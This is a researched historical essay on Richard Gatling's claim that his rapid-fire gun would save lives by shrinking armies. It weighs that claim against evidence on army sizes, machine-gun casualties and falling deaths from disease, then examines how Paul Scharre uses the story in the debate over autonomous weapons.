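# Richard Gatling's hope that his gun would save lives, and its use as a warning about autonomous weapons

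## What Gatling said about his gun, and when he said it

Richard Jordan Gatling (1818–1903) was an American inventor who patented the Gatling gun in 1862, during the American Civil War. The gun has several rotating barrels, and it loads, fires and ejects cartridges as long as someone turns its crank. In 1877 he wrote that he had meant it to save lives by letting armies be smaller, so that fewer men would face battle and disease. The machine gun came later, and it loads and fires automatically while the gunner holds the trigger. The Maxim gun of the 1880s was the first to use its own recoil for this. In *Army of None* (2018), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre retells Gatling's story as a caution about claims that autonomous weapons will make war more humane. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention.

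How well Gatling's story works as a warning depends first on what he claimed. He made two different arguments for his gun, to different people, and the famous letter contains only one.

### How the gun worked

Before the war Gatling mostly designed farm machinery. His biographer Julia Keller says in a 2010 HistoryNet article that the gun used the same basic idea as his seed planter, which dropped seed from a hopper as the farmer turned a crank. His patent, *Improvement in revolving battery-guns* (Google Patents), describes a central shaft carrying six ordinary rifle barrels, with a grooved cylinder called the carrier behind them. Behind the carrier is another cylinder, which holds six locks, the spring-driven hammers that fire the shots. All of these parts turn together.

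The crew first loaded powder and bullets into short steel tubes, each with a percussion cap at its rear end, and put the tubes in a hopper on top of the gun. The crank turned the shaft through a small gear and a larger one. A tube rolled down into a groove of the carrier, directly behind a barrel, and travelled round with it. As they turned, a slope on a fixed ring drew the hammer back against its spring. Meanwhile, a bulge on a fixed disk pushed the whole lock forward, pressing the tube tight against the barrel. Once past the top of the slope, the hammer snapped onto the cap and fired the shot. The empty tube then fell out under its own weight further round, and someone had to pick it up and reload it. Each of the six barrels fired once per turn of the shaft.

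Gatling got rid of the tubes in his 1865 model. A sliding bolt now pushed a copper cartridge straight into the barrel, fired it and pulled out the empty case. In the patent case *Palmer v. Gatling Gun Co* (1881), Shipman quotes an expert witness who described the result as "a number of independent guns revolving together on a common axis".

That arrangement dealt with the heat. The best-known rival, the Ager or "coffee-mill" gun, also had a hopper and a crank but only one barrel, and its inventor limited it to 120 shots a minute. George Chinn's history of the machine gun for the US Navy, in ibiblio's *Billinghurst Requa Battery*, quotes a British officer who watched one fire at about that rate. He saw the barrel turn red, then nearly white, and drops of molten metal run from the muzzle. In Gatling's gun, each barrel cooled while the other five fired. Sources disagree about how fast the early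 model shot. Jerry Morelock, in a 2019 article for HistoryNet, quotes the men who tested it for the governor of Indiana in July 1862, who reported 150 rounds a minute. Sterling (2000), in *Richard Jordan Gatling (American National Biography)*, gives 350. Delahanty (2015), in *Richard Jordan Gatling and His Gun*, uses a figure of 300 and points out that this is only 50 per barrel, less than half the rate of the Ager's single barrel.

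### The letter of 1877

Keller describes the recipient of the letter only as a friend. Marcot (1991), in *The Development of the Gatling Gun*, identifies her in a note as Miss Lizzie Jarvis and dates the letter to 15 June 1877. He cites it as a private letter and does not say who holds it.

Gatling begins by saying that in 1861 he was living in Indianapolis, where almost every day he watched troops leave for the front and the wounded, sick and dead come back. C. J. Chivers writes in *The Gun* (2010), in a passage included in VPM's *Excerpt*, that Gatling had taken to looking into the caskets at the railroad depot.

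Gatling then writes that most of the dead died from "sickness and exposure incident to the service" rather than from the fighting. Morelock quotes the letter without this clause. Without it, the argument looks close to absurd, because a gun that does the shooting of a hundred men seems an unlikely way to reduce deaths from gunfire. But if most soldiers die from conditions in army camps, anything that keeps men out of the camps will save them, however deadly it is on the battlefield.

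Gatling thought of a gun that would fire fast enough to "enable one man to do as much battle duty as a hundred". He reasoned that it would to a great extent "supersede the necessity of large armies", and that men would therefore be much less exposed to battle and disease. This is the substitution argument: a weapon that does the work of many soldiers lets armies shrink, so fewer people face death.

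Gatling's ratio is inflated. A company broadside of about 1864, which Marcot quotes, asks for five to eight men to work the gun at full capacity. If the gun, at 200 rounds a minute, matched a hundred riflemen firing two shots a minute each, every member of the crew replaced between twelve and twenty men. That is still a large saving, so the inflated ratio does little harm to his argument. The problem is that he infers a smaller army from a reduced "necessity" for men. The gun lowers the number of men a general needs to deliver a given amount of fire, but it makes the army smaller only if the general still wants the same amount of fire, and Gatling gives no reason why he would.

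The lives Gatling spoke of saving were those of soldiers on the side that had the gun. In an undated interview that Chivers quotes, he said that once a single gun could replace a hundred soldiers, "ninety and nine could remain at home" and the country would keep them. The letter does not mention the men the gun would be fired at.

### What he told buyers

In his patent of 4 November 1862, Gatling says his object is a simple and durable firearm for attack or defence, lighter than field artillery, easy to transport, quick to fire, and one "that can be operated by few men". The last point is the first half of the substitution argument. The patent does not mention the second half, about smaller armies and saved lives, though one would hardly expect a patent to do so.

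Gatling made a different argument in the sales brochure he wrote in 1863. In a passage that Keller quotes, he told buyers that no body of troops could be made to withstand such a weapon, because "men will not fight on such terms of inequality" or when they have no chance of winning. This is the deterrence argument, the claim that a weapon is so deadly that opponents will give up or not fight at all.

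Writers on Gatling tend to treat substitution and deterrence as the same argument. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* (2025), an online version of a 1950s article, places him among the inventors who hoped to discourage people from fighting by making war more terrible. As proof it quotes the 1877 letter, which doesn't contain that idea. The difference matters because the two arguments depend on responses from different sides. Substitution works only if the government that buys the gun responds by fielding fewer men, which can be checked by looking at the size of armies. It doesn't require the enemy to be frightened. Deterrence requires the enemy to stay away or surrender, and the buyer can keep as many soldiers as it likes.

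Deterrence of this kind also requires inequality, as Gatling wrote in his own brochure, so only one side can have the gun. Yet his efforts to sell it widely worked against that condition. In October 1863, as Chinn recounts, he sent a full description of the gun to a French artillery officer and suggested showing it to Napoleon III. When the French asked to buy one for a trial, he refused to sell just one and offered a hundred. His later customers included both Russia and Turkey, which were at war with each other by 1877.

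Gatling did have one case of deterrence to cite, though it involved a mob rather than an army. He later claimed that during the New York riots against conscription in July 1863, the mere sight of three of his guns at a newspaper office had turned away an attack. Morelock places the guns at the *Tribune*, while Marcot and Delahanty place them at the *New York Times*.

On 18 February 1864 Gatling wrote to President Lincoln, whose ordnance officers kept turning him down. Lincoln did not reply. The passages that Morelock quotes are a sales pitch. Gatling assures the President that the gun is no "coffee mill gun" and is "just the thing needed to aid in crushing the present rebellion". In Chinn's paraphrase, he also called it an act of Providence for putting the rebellion down quickly. A quick victory would presumably have saved lives, but these passages come no closer to stating a humane purpose.

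### How far to believe him

The letter to Miss Jarvis, written some fifteen years after the invention, is the earliest statement of the disease motive that any of these writers quotes. An older one may well exist, but the motive is absent from the patent and from the quoted parts of the brochure, the broadside and the letter to Lincoln. If Gatling believed his gun could make large armies unnecessary, he had a strong reason to tell Lincoln so, because by 1864 the Union was conscripting men against violent resistance.

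The labour-saving half of the idea, by contrast, is certainly old. Around 1865, according to American Heritage's *1862 One Hundred and Twenty-five Years Ago* (1987), Gatling said his gun was to other firearms what McCormick's reaper was to the sickle. Other inventors made similar promises. *Letter from Henry T. Leslie to Abraham Lincoln, September 23, 1862* offered a weapon that would do the work of a thousand men in a space with room for thirty to fifty. Even after 1877, the case for Gatling's gun could leave out disease. In July 1879 a New Zealand newspaper, the Thames Star, reported in *The Gatling Battery Gun* that Gatling recommended the gun for its accuracy, its steadiness and its crew of only four, so that "the exposure of life is less".

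There are other accounts of where the gun came from. Sterling and Chinn both mention that a Colonel R. A. Maxwell may have suggested it, and Chinn adds that Gatling designed it to defend buildings, causeways and bridges. Marcot says a friend, the future President Benjamin Harrison, encouraged Gatling to turn to weapons. These accounts don't rule out the caskets at the depot as a motive, since Gatling could have had his own reason for building the gun and also acted on someone's suggestion.

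Chivers writes that Gatling's records make it clear that profit drove him, though he never stopped claiming that he had started out of compassion. Keller more or less accepts the humanitarian purpose. She reports that towards the end of his life he sometimes regretted the gun, having seen what it did and that it had not deterred war as he had hoped. Her article gives no date or quotation for the regret. If she is right, he was disappointed by the failure of the deterrence argument, which is not the argument in the letter. Forgotten Weapons' *Book Review* accuses her biography of ignoring facts that didn't fit its account, though it agrees that Gatling had no dark secrets.

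Gatling's sales talk counts somewhat against his claim that he built the gun to save lives. After the war he boasted that General Benjamin Butler had fired the guns on the Confederates at Petersburg and caused "great consternation and slaughter". Morelock doubts that this happened, but it is an odd thing for a man to boast about if he built the gun out of pity. Still, he could have wanted both to make money and to save lives. Money explains why he kept selling guns for decades, but not why he told the story about disease to Miss Jarvis, who was presumably not a buyer, although a famous man may try to improve his reputation in private letters too. He probably believed the story by 1877, but it is unclear whether he believed it in 1861. His reasoning has to be judged separately from his motive, because if armies had shrunk, he would have been right even if he had only wanted money.

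Gatling's wartime loyalties are even less clear. Keller says he opposed slavery and therefore offered the gun only to the Union. The older American Heritage article says he belonged to a secret organisation of Copperheads (Northerners who opposed the war) and also offered the gun to the Confederacy, but it cites no document for the offer. During the war, General Henry Carrington, who commanded the District of Indiana, reported that Gatling was one of the most active and dangerous men in the Order of American Knights, a group of Confederate sympathisers. Morelock suspects that competitors spread the rumour of disloyalty, and Marcot says that nobody ever proved it. In a handwritten letter of June 1879, which Christie's catalogued as *Gatling, Richard Jordan. Autograph letter signed*, Gatling complains that soldiers drove Democrats from the polls in Indianapolis in 1864. The letter shows that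 he was an aggrieved Democrat, which is far from showing that he was a traitor. If the worst accusations were true, they would cast more doubt on his letter to Lincoln than on his letter to Miss Jarvis, since the substitution argument works equally well for either army.

A more awkward letter is dated 24 August 1877, ten weeks after the one to Miss Jarvis. In it, the Gatling Gun Company suggested that John W. Garrett, president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, buy guns in case of further strikes. His company had cut wages that July, and the strikes that followed spread across the country and left more than a hundred people dead. The Gatling company said that four or five men could work a gun, that it could "clear a street or track, and keep it clear", and that "a few tried employees" would therefore be all the defence Garrett needed. The treasurer, Edgar T. Welles, signed the letter, and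 nothing shows that Gatling wrote or approved it. Its provenance is also weak, because the text comes from a blog post, Harry's Place's *[O]ne Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (2013), which gives no archive reference. Duke University does hold a letter that Gatling wrote to Welles in 1880, so the two men knew each other. If the 1877 letter is genuine, the company was using only the first half of the substitution argument, that a few men could do the work of many, to sell guns for use against the railroad's other workers.

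## What rapid-fire guns did to armies and to deaths in war

Gatling was largely right about that first half of the substitution argument, which is the easiest part to check. For the second half to hold, armies had to shrink as a result, and fewer soldiers had to die because armies were smaller.

### Firepower per man

A trained soldier could fire a rifled musket about three times a minute, so a Gatling gun firing 300 rounds a minute fired as many rounds as 100 muskets. With a crew of four, that is 25 muskets per man, somewhat more than the twelve to twenty that the company's broadside implied.

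Three hundred rounds a minute is a reasonable figure for a Gatling gun of the 1870s with good cartridges, but generous for the gun of 1862. Sterling notes that the first model sometimes jammed when its crew fired too fast. Chinn's chapter on the gun, on ibiblio, says that a later model advertised at 300 to 500 rounds a minute barely passed 200 at a trial in Vienna, because the cartridges fitted badly. The chapter also quotes the report of a US Navy trial near Annapolis in October 1873, where the gun did much better. It fired the first 4,000 cartridges in 10 minutes and 48 seconds, or about 370 a minute. The next day it fired 63,600 more in less than four hours of actual firing, or at least 265 a minute, without anyone cleaning the barrels.

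The gun was also more accurate than infantry. Chinn writes that at a trial in Baden in 1869, one Gatling gun and 100 hand-picked infantrymen with breech-loading rifles fired the same number of bullets at a target 800 metres away. The gun hit with 88 per cent of its bullets and the infantry with 27 per cent. Chinn thinks the heat and smoke of battle would have widened the gap, though smoke would have hindered the gunner too.

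However, counting only a crew of four leaves out the men who kept the gun supplied, including the wagon drivers. The cartridge of the 1865 model held a 566-grain bullet and 54 grains of powder, about 40 grams together. At 300 rounds a minute, the gun used 12 kilograms of lead and powder a minute, and an hour of steady fire would have taken more than 700 kilograms.

The advantage also shrank as rifles improved. By 1914 a trained British infantryman could fire about fifteen aimed rounds a minute. Machine guns of the time could in theory fire more than 500, but 1914-1918-online's *Machine Gun* (2015), by Paul Cornish of the Imperial War Museum, puts rapid fire in combat at about 250. At those rates a machine gun replaced about 17 riflemen instead of 100, before subtracting its crew.

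### Why armies did not shrink

Suppose two armies of 1,000 riflemen face each other, and each man fires three rounds a minute. Ten Gatling guns crewed by 40 men can match either army's 3,000 rounds a minute. But an army that keeps all 1,000 men and puts them on 250 guns can fire 75,000 rounds a minute, 25 times as many.

| What the armies do | Army A: men | Army A: rounds a minute | Army B: men | Army B: rounds a minute |
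|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their rifles | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Both adopt the gun and shrink | 40 | 3,000 | 40 | 3,000 |
| Both adopt the gun, only A shrinks | 40 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 75,000 |
| Both adopt the gun, neither shrinks | 1,000 | 75,000 | 1,000 | 75,000 |

Gatling's hope is the second row, where each side keeps 960 men at home and neither gains an advantage. But neither general can safely shrink his army unless the other does too, and nothing about the gun forces the other to do so. If the enemy shrinks his army, a general who keeps all 1,000 men has 25 times the enemy's fire. If the enemy doesn't, a general who sends 960 men home faces 25 times his own. Each general is better off keeping his men whatever the enemy does, so both armies end up in the last row, with everyone still in the field and far more bullets fired. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

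No real army could put every man on a gun, because it needs cooks, drivers and sentries, and guns cost money. General Butler paid $12,000 for twelve guns with carriages and ammunition, so 250 would have cost about a quarter of a million dollars. These limits make the last row less extreme, but they don't give either side a reason to send men home.

The First World War looked much more like the last row than the second. According to Payne's *British Medical Casualties on the Western Front Part 2* (2018), the British army went from a few hundred machine guns in 1914 to over 100,000 in 1918. On the Marne, the Germans had 3.5 machine guns per kilometre of front in 1914 and 31.5 in 1918, according to 1914-1918-online. Both armies had millions of men at the time.

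Something like Gatling's substitution did happen late in that war. The historian Dennis Showalter writes in a 2017 article for HistoryNet that by the end the British, French and German armies had all cut the number of men in a division, since they could spare equipment more easily than soldiers. But they did this because they were running out of men, after suffering the losses that Gatling wanted to prevent.

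The best evidence on army size over a longer period comes from *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012), which has figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Its 443 observations each cover one country in one year of war. The average wartime force was about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century, 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.76 million in the twentieth.

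To find out when the change came, they compared the size of each country's forces before and after three dates. They found no significant change after 1789, the year of the French Revolution. After 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war, forces were about 2 million men larger on average. After 1970, around when modern cruise missiles appeared, they were about 1.2 million smaller. As a share of population, the fall after 1970 cancelled nearly all of the earlier rise.

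*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) attributes the rise of mass armies to railways. Before railways, an army lived mostly off the land it marched through, and an army of millions would have starved. Trains removed that limit. The paper attributes the decline of mass armies to precise long-range weapons, which let a country deliver explosives without bringing large numbers of men to the battlefield. An earlier version of the paper reached the same conclusions.

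Gatling patented his gun only three years after 1859, so a simple comparison of armies before and after that date would credit railways with anything that rapid-fire guns did. Onorato and colleagues use a better test, based on the length of each country's railway track. Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more men in wartime, and once they accounted for track, the jump after 1859 became small and statistically insignificant. They have no measure of machine guns, so their results cannot show whether the guns made armies larger or smaller. If the guns did shrink armies, the growth that came with railways outweighed that effect.

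They also tested whether countries respond to one another, and found that a great power mobilised more of its people when neighbouring great powers did. The two-army example predicts this, but a shared war or shared technology could produce the same pattern.

Their result for precision weapons comes closest in this history to supporting Gatling, because it suggests that a weapon can make mass armies less attractive. It is also the weaker of their two results. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, substituting nuclear weapons for cruise missiles gives similar results, and the link disappears when they leave out both world wars. Even if the result is right, armies shrank about a century after Gatling's letter and because of a different kind of weapon.

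### Who did the dying

Gatling's argument worked best when only one side had the gun. Chinn says that Britain used it more than any other country in building an empire, and that it did more than any other weapon to shift the odds in Britain's favour. American Heritage reports that 370 men with a few Gatling guns held Alexandria for four days against thousands of rioters and Egyptian troops after British forces landed there in 1882. The guns took the place of soldiers, much as Gatling had described. The same article says that a single gun killed 473 Zulus in a few minutes in 1879, but it doesn't name the battle or say who counted the dead. If riflemen were firing too, it would be hard to know how many the gun had killed.

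The battle of Omdurman in Sudan, in September 1898, is much better documented. By then the Maxim gun had replaced the Gatling as the leading weapon of its kind. About 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers under General Kitchener faced roughly 50,000 followers of the Khalifa, the ruler of Sudan, who charged across open ground. Kitchener's better-armed army won with fewer than fifty men killed, while the Khalifa's lost around 10,000 or more. Artillery, gunboats and rifles did much of the killing, so the Maxim guns were only part of the reason for the lopsided result.

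This was a slaughter, and it was a success only if one counts just the soldiers on the side with the guns, as Gatling's letter does. According to Chinn, the operators the company sent abroad to demonstrate the gun sometimes used it against a prospective customer's enemies and drove off a charge.

Both sides had machine guns in 1914, and the guns killed enormous numbers of people, but how many is uncertain. American Heritage credits Chinn with the claim that machine guns caused 92 per cent of the casualties of the First World War. Chinn warns in the preface to *The Machine Gun* (1951) that the book has "the inevitable errors of all first editions", and if the figure is his, it is probably wrong.

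The British official medical statistics suggest a much lower figure. A 1931 newspaper summary, Papers Past's *Eleven Millions*, reports that in large samples of wounds, shells caused about 58 per cent and bullets 39 per cent. Bombs and bayonets caused most of the rest. The 39 per cent covers all bullets, including rifle bullets.

These samples cover only men whom doctors treated. A contributor to Great War Forum's *casualties due to artillery* (2008) points out that they leave out soldiers who were killed outright or died before they could be evacuated, and that the proportions among those men may have been different. Another contributor adds that doctors could hardly tell a machine-gun bullet from a rifle bullet, and sometimes recorded shrapnel wounds as gunshot wounds.

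Even so, adding the missing dead would not close the gap. American Rifleman's *Grim Reapers* (2017) gives totals for the whole war of more than 8 million battlefield deaths and 22 million wounded. If machine guns had caused all those deaths, which they did not, and every bullet wound, at the British rate of 39 per cent of wounds, they would account for about 16.6 million of the 30 million killed and wounded, or 55 per cent. The British rate may not hold for other armies, but to reach 92 per cent on the same assumption about deaths, machine guns would need to have caused nearly nine in ten wounds.

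1914-1918-online's *War Losses* warns that terms like "casualties" mislead in tables of war losses. For example, the official total of about 11 million casualties in the British Expeditionary Force includes the sick, who outnumbered battle casualties by two to one, so all weapons together caused only about a third of the total.

A more believable estimate is that machine guns caused between 20 and 40 per cent of battlefield deaths. American Rifleman gives 20 to 25 per cent as the conservative consensus and says that some historians go up to 40, but it does not explain how they arrived at these numbers. Cornish, more cautiously, says that artillery caused most of the deaths and that no figures exist for how many gunshot wounds came from machine guns, although he thinks they caused far more than rifles did. Some German units reported in 1917 that machine guns used up to 90 per cent of their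 small-arms ammunition, which fits his view, but ammunition use is a poor guide to how many bullets hit.

The American military historian Trevor Dupuy argued that armies lost a smaller share of their men on each day of battle as weapons grew deadlier, because the soldiers spread out. Men scattered across a wide area or dug into the ground are harder for a machine gun to hit than men standing shoulder to shoulder. Critics object that many of the numbers in his models rest on his own judgement, and averages over many battles also hide days of very heavy loss. Even if he was right, the trend gives little support to Gatling's hope, because it concerns losses per man per day, and battles that had once lasted a day or two now lasted for months. An army that loses 1 per cent of its strength every day for a hundred days, and replaces the men as it goes, has lost as many soldiers as it started with.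 Gatling had also expected his gun to save lives by letting armies send fewer men to war, but the lower daily rate came from soldiers changing how they fought under fire.

### Disease

Disease was the strongest part of Gatling's case, and the facts supported him. By the usual count, disease killed about two thirds of the roughly 620,000 soldiers who died in the American Civil War. Newer estimates based on census returns raise the total to about 700,000 or 750,000, but the two-thirds share still rests on the older records because census returns don't record how the missing men died.

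The number of soldiers who die of disease is the number exposed multiplied by the death rate. Gatling wanted to reduce the first of these. What actually fell was the second. For enteric fever, a group of infections that includes typhoid, Papers Past gives the British army's deaths per thousand men:

| Where and when | Deaths per 1,000 men |
|---|---|
| South African War (1899–1902) | 14.45 |
| Dardanelles, First World War | 2.82 |
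| France, 1915 | 0.26 |
| France, 1918 | 0.01 |

Gatling hoped to save lives by shrinking armies. If each soldier's risk of dying from enteric fever had stayed at the South African rate, Britain would have had to send home 98 of every 100 men to bring deaths from the disease down to the number in France in 1915. Instead, it sent a far larger army to France than it had sent to South Africa, and the disease almost disappeared from that army.

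Sanitation and medicine reduced soldiers' deaths from disease, and this work began before Gatling built his gun. Bricknell and Bergman (2025), in *Two Hundred Years of British Army Casualties and Statistics*, trace it to the Royal Commission that followed the Crimean War of 1853–1856, when preventable disease killed huge numbers of British soldiers. The commission found that even soldiers stationed at home died at nearly twice the rate of civilians of the same age. It told army doctors to advise commanders on camps, barracks, food and clothing as well as treat the sick. It also recommended that the army publish its medical statistics. In an 1864 manual for army doctors, such figures were used to support the case for proper standards of water supply, rations and housing. The annual returns later showed sickness and death falling as living conditions improved.

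Progress against disease was uneven. In South Africa the medical service was short of staff and struggled with typhoid outbreaks. Some soldiers received Almroth Wright's new typhoid vaccine, but the army collected no data on how well it worked, partly because of the war and partly because Wright disliked statistics. By the First World War the army was inoculating men on a large scale. It is hard to separate the vaccine's effect on the later fall in deaths from that of cleaner water and better camps, but machine guns explain none of the fall. This is fairly clear from the Dardanelles campaign, where British troops had the same kinds of weapons as those in France but died of enteric fever at about eleven times the rate in 1915.

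Better medicine also helped to keep armies large. The official statisticians calculated that 93 per cent of the sick and injured in the British forces, and 82 per cent of the wounded, eventually returned to some form of duty. According to the newspaper summary, this was very valuable in a long war, when a country had to keep vast forces up to strength.

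## How Paul Scharre applies the story to autonomous weapons

Armies did not shrink as Gatling had hoped, and Paul Scharre based his warning about autonomous weapons on that failure. Scharre fought in Iraq and Afghanistan as a US Army Ranger. Later, as a civilian analyst in the Pentagon, he led the group that drafted the official US policy on autonomy in weapons. *Army of None*, his book, points out that this policy does not ban autonomous weapons. After the Pentagon, he moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

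In an April 2018 interview with C4ISRNET, *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war*, Scharre said he had planned to start his history of automated weapons in the 1970s. He then realised that homing weapons went back to the Second World War and that the machine gun also had some automation. When he read Julia Keller's biography of Gatling, *Mr. Gatling's Terrible Marvel* (2008), he felt he had "stumbled across pure gold". Keller had already compared Gatling to the makers of the atomic bomb, so Scharre was not the first to connect him with a later weapon.

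### From the crank to the drone

Gatling opens the third chapter of *Army of None*, which explains what an autonomous weapon is. Scharre writes that the Gatling gun was not one, but that it began a long process in which weapons took over more and more of a soldier's tasks. His main examples are these:

| Weapon | What the weapon does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gatling gun | Loads, fires and ejects | Aims and turns the crank |
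| Maxim gun | Reloads and keeps firing by itself | Aims and holds the trigger |
| German homing torpedo, 1943 | Steers towards the sound of a ship | Decides to attack that ship |
| Israeli Harpy drone | Searches for enemy radars and attacks them | Chooses the area and launches it |

Scharre explains why only the Harpy is an autonomous weapon by comparing it with HARM, an American missile that also attacks radars. A HARM has about four and a half minutes to find its target, so the pilot must know of a particular radar before launch. A Harpy can search for two and a half hours, so whoever launches it needs only to suspect that there are radars in the area.

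Scharre briefly tells Gatling's story, quoting the letter and then Gatling's comparison of his gun to a mechanical reaper. He then turns to the Maxim gun, which the British used to defeat much larger forces in Africa. For a time, he writes, machine guns might have seemed "to the British at least" to lessen the toll of war. But in the First World War both sides had them. Scharre cites the Somme, where Britain lost 20,000 men in a day, and returns to the reaper to describe men cut down like grain.

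The words "to the British at least" matter because only the British side had few casualties in the African victories. OODA Loop's *A.I. Is Changing War. We Are Not Ready* gives figures for the opening battle of the First Matabele War of 1893–1894. About 700 men on the British South Africa Company's side, with five Maxim guns, helped drive off more than 5,000 Ndebele warriors. About 1,500 of the warriors died, along with a handful of the company's soldiers.

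### The lesson he drew

Scharre explained what Gatling's mistake means for autonomous weapons in the 2018 interview, rather than in this passage. He called the story a cautionary tale. Gatling had wanted fewer soldiers on the battlefield, "and yet the exact opposite happened". Automatic firing let one person do far more damage, but armies used it to do more damage overall and kept just as many soldiers. Scharre thought it even more important that political and military leaders in the First World War had failed to grasp the horrors the new guns would bring.

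Scharre is right that the guns multiplied one person's firepower and that armies did not shrink. His phrase "the exact opposite" is harder to defend. Armies did grow, but railways explain the growth better than guns do. Far more soldiers died in 1914–1918 than in the Civil War, but artillery killed most of them. Gatling's own gun played little part. Delahanty calls it perhaps the most under-used weapon in the Union's arsenal, and the machine guns used in the trenches were later models.

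Scharre could have made his point about foresight more strongly. In 1914 European generals still expected their infantry to get through machine-gun fire, even though they had the colonial battles to learn from and their observers had watched Russia and Japan use machine guns against each other in Manchuria in 1904–1905.

Scharre also said that the story contains the arguments on both sides of today's debate about autonomous weapons, but he did not list them. Presumably the argument in favour is Gatling's wish to keep soldiers out of danger, and the argument against is what happened once both sides in a war had the guns.

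### How accurate the retelling is

The biggest distortion concerns disease. Scharre writes that Gatling built the gun after seeing young men come home wounded or dead from the "unrelenting bloodshed" of the war, but Gatling wrote that most of the dead he saw had died of sickness. The sentence Scharre quotes mentions "battle and disease", but a reader who has just read about bloodshed will probably overlook "disease". Like Morelock's shortened quotation of the letter, this makes Gatling look more naive than he was.

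Scharre also states as fact that Gatling wanted to save lives. The main evidence is Gatling's 1877 letter, but Scharre doesn't date it, so readers could easily think Gatling wrote it during the war. *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, dynomight's blog post about inventors and the effects of their inventions, even dates the words to 1861.

Scharre's figure of 20,000 deaths at the Somme is about right for the first day of the battle, 1 July 1916. That day 19,240 British soldiers died, and total British casualties were more than 57,000. But Scharre writes that automatic weapons mowed down all 20,000, and nobody has a count that could show this. German artillery also shelled the attackers, both in their crowded trenches and in the open. The historians Robin Prior and Trevor Wilson, in *The Somme* (2005), put much of the blame on the British bombardment, which had failed to silence either the German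 machine guns or the artillery.

Machine guns probably killed a larger share of the men that day than in the war as a whole, when bullets of all kinds caused about 39 per cent of British wounds, because thousands of men were walking or running across open ground towards guns that still worked. It is safe to say that machine guns killed a great many of the 20,000.

Others who retell the story exaggerate more. McMullan (2018), in *Will the Geneva Convention Cover Robots?*, writes that Gatling's gun led to a weapon that raised the level of killing "by several orders of magnitude", and asks whether history is repeating itself with artificial intelligence. Several orders of magnitude would mean at least a thousandfold increase. Combat killed roughly 200,000 soldiers in the Civil War and more than 8 million in the First World War, about forty times as many. Even that increase can't all be attributed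 to the gun, because the figures cover all weapons and the First World War involved many more countries.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

Scharre uses the story mainly to argue against the idea that robots will fight wars in place of people. He told it again in December 2025 on the 80,000 Hours podcast, after the host, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether automated weapons would mean far fewer human casualties. Scharre said he did not believe they would, and gave the Gatling gun as a cautionary tale.

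Scharre accepts that automation lets armies do more with fewer people. He imagines 10,000 drones on the front in Ukraine, which need 10,000 people to fly them. With autonomous drones, one person could launch a swarm of 100. This happens to be the same ratio that Gatling promised, and it gives an army the same choice. It could keep its 10,000 drones and send 9,900 pilots home, or keep all its pilots and launch a million drones.

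Scharre expects the economics to favour larger numbers of drones. Each new pilot takes time and money to train, but once someone has written a drone's software, copying it costs almost nothing. Armies would still have to build the drones, carry them to the front and maintain them, so a million is more than most could manage. As with the price of Gatling guns, these costs are no reason for an army to use fewer soldiers.

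Scharre has two other reasons to doubt that people will leave the battlefield. An enemy can jam long-range radio links, so some of the people who direct the robots will have to stay fairly close to them. He also thinks that "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end", because a country that loses only robots has not lost enough to make it give up. He points to Ukraine, where much of the war has become a test of which side will endure its losses for longer. His second reason is a guess about politics and does not follow from Gatling's story. Scharre himself says that countries generally, though not always, give way when the other side is much stronger. A country that had lost all its robots and faced an enemy with thousands left might give way for that reason.

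### Fewer civilian deaths

Scharre takes the precision argument much more seriously. According to this argument, a weapon that chooses or hits its targets better than people do will kill fewer civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a well-known version of it in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Soldiers who fear for their lives may shoot before they know whom they are shooting at. A robot does not need to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire when it is unsure. It also feels no anger, takes no revenge, and could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.

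Arkin argues that robots could eventually behave better than real soldiers do, though he does not claim they would be perfect. He cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

In 2018, the US government made a broader case in *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper it submitted to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The paper describes munitions that destroy or disable themselves so that they do not kill civilians after the fighting has moved on, and software that helps commanders locate civilians and estimate how an attack will affect them. The paper also says that automatic identification and tracking of targets could make attacks more accurate, and that unmanned machines could reduce the need to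 fire immediately in self-defence. Several of these benefits do not require an autonomous weapon. For example, software could warn a commander about civilians while people still choose every target.

On the podcast, Scharre called the case for greater precision "super strong". His main evidence is the history of bombing. In the Second World War, air forces had to drop enormous numbers of bombs to hit a factory or a bridge, and destroyed whole cities. Bombs guided by laser or satellite can now hit a single building. He adds that people's expectations have also changed, so much that Americans debating drone strikes came to expect no civilian deaths.

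This history shows that machines can guide a bomb to a target that people have chosen, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can choose the target. Scharre carefully distinguishes between the two. He thinks AI could become better than people at telling whether a man in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake. Judging whether the man is an enemy is harder, because civilians may carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, while a man with a shovel may have just buried a bomb. Scharre also says that precision saves civilians only if an army is trying to spare them.

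Scharre did not mention Gatling in this part of the conversation. Gatling had promised to save soldiers, and he made no claim about civilians in his letter.

### Scharre's own position

Scharre wants armies to use technology that makes war more precise, but he wants people to stay in control of it. He often explains why with a story from Afghanistan in 2004. A girl of five or six, herding two goats, circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre says the laws of war would have allowed the soldiers to shoot her because she was taking part in the fighting. None of them suggested it. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in May 2018, he said a machine programmed to comply with those laws would have killed her.

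That conclusion holds only if the machine is programmed to attack everyone it legally can. The laws of war permit attacks on combatants but don't require them, so a programmer could add a rule against shooting children. The story better supports the more modest point that programmers would have to think of such cases in advance, whereas the soldiers didn't have to.

In the same talk, Scharre described an autonomous weapon that would already be lawful, a robotic vessel that hunts submarines. It is unlikely to attack a school or a hospital by mistake, because a large metal object deep under water is almost certainly a submarine. The danger is that the submarine might be friendly. He therefore judges autonomous weapons partly by where they operate. He also worries about their speed. Automated trading programs have caused sudden stock market crashes, and he fears that autonomous weapons could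 similarly escalate a conflict before people could stop them.

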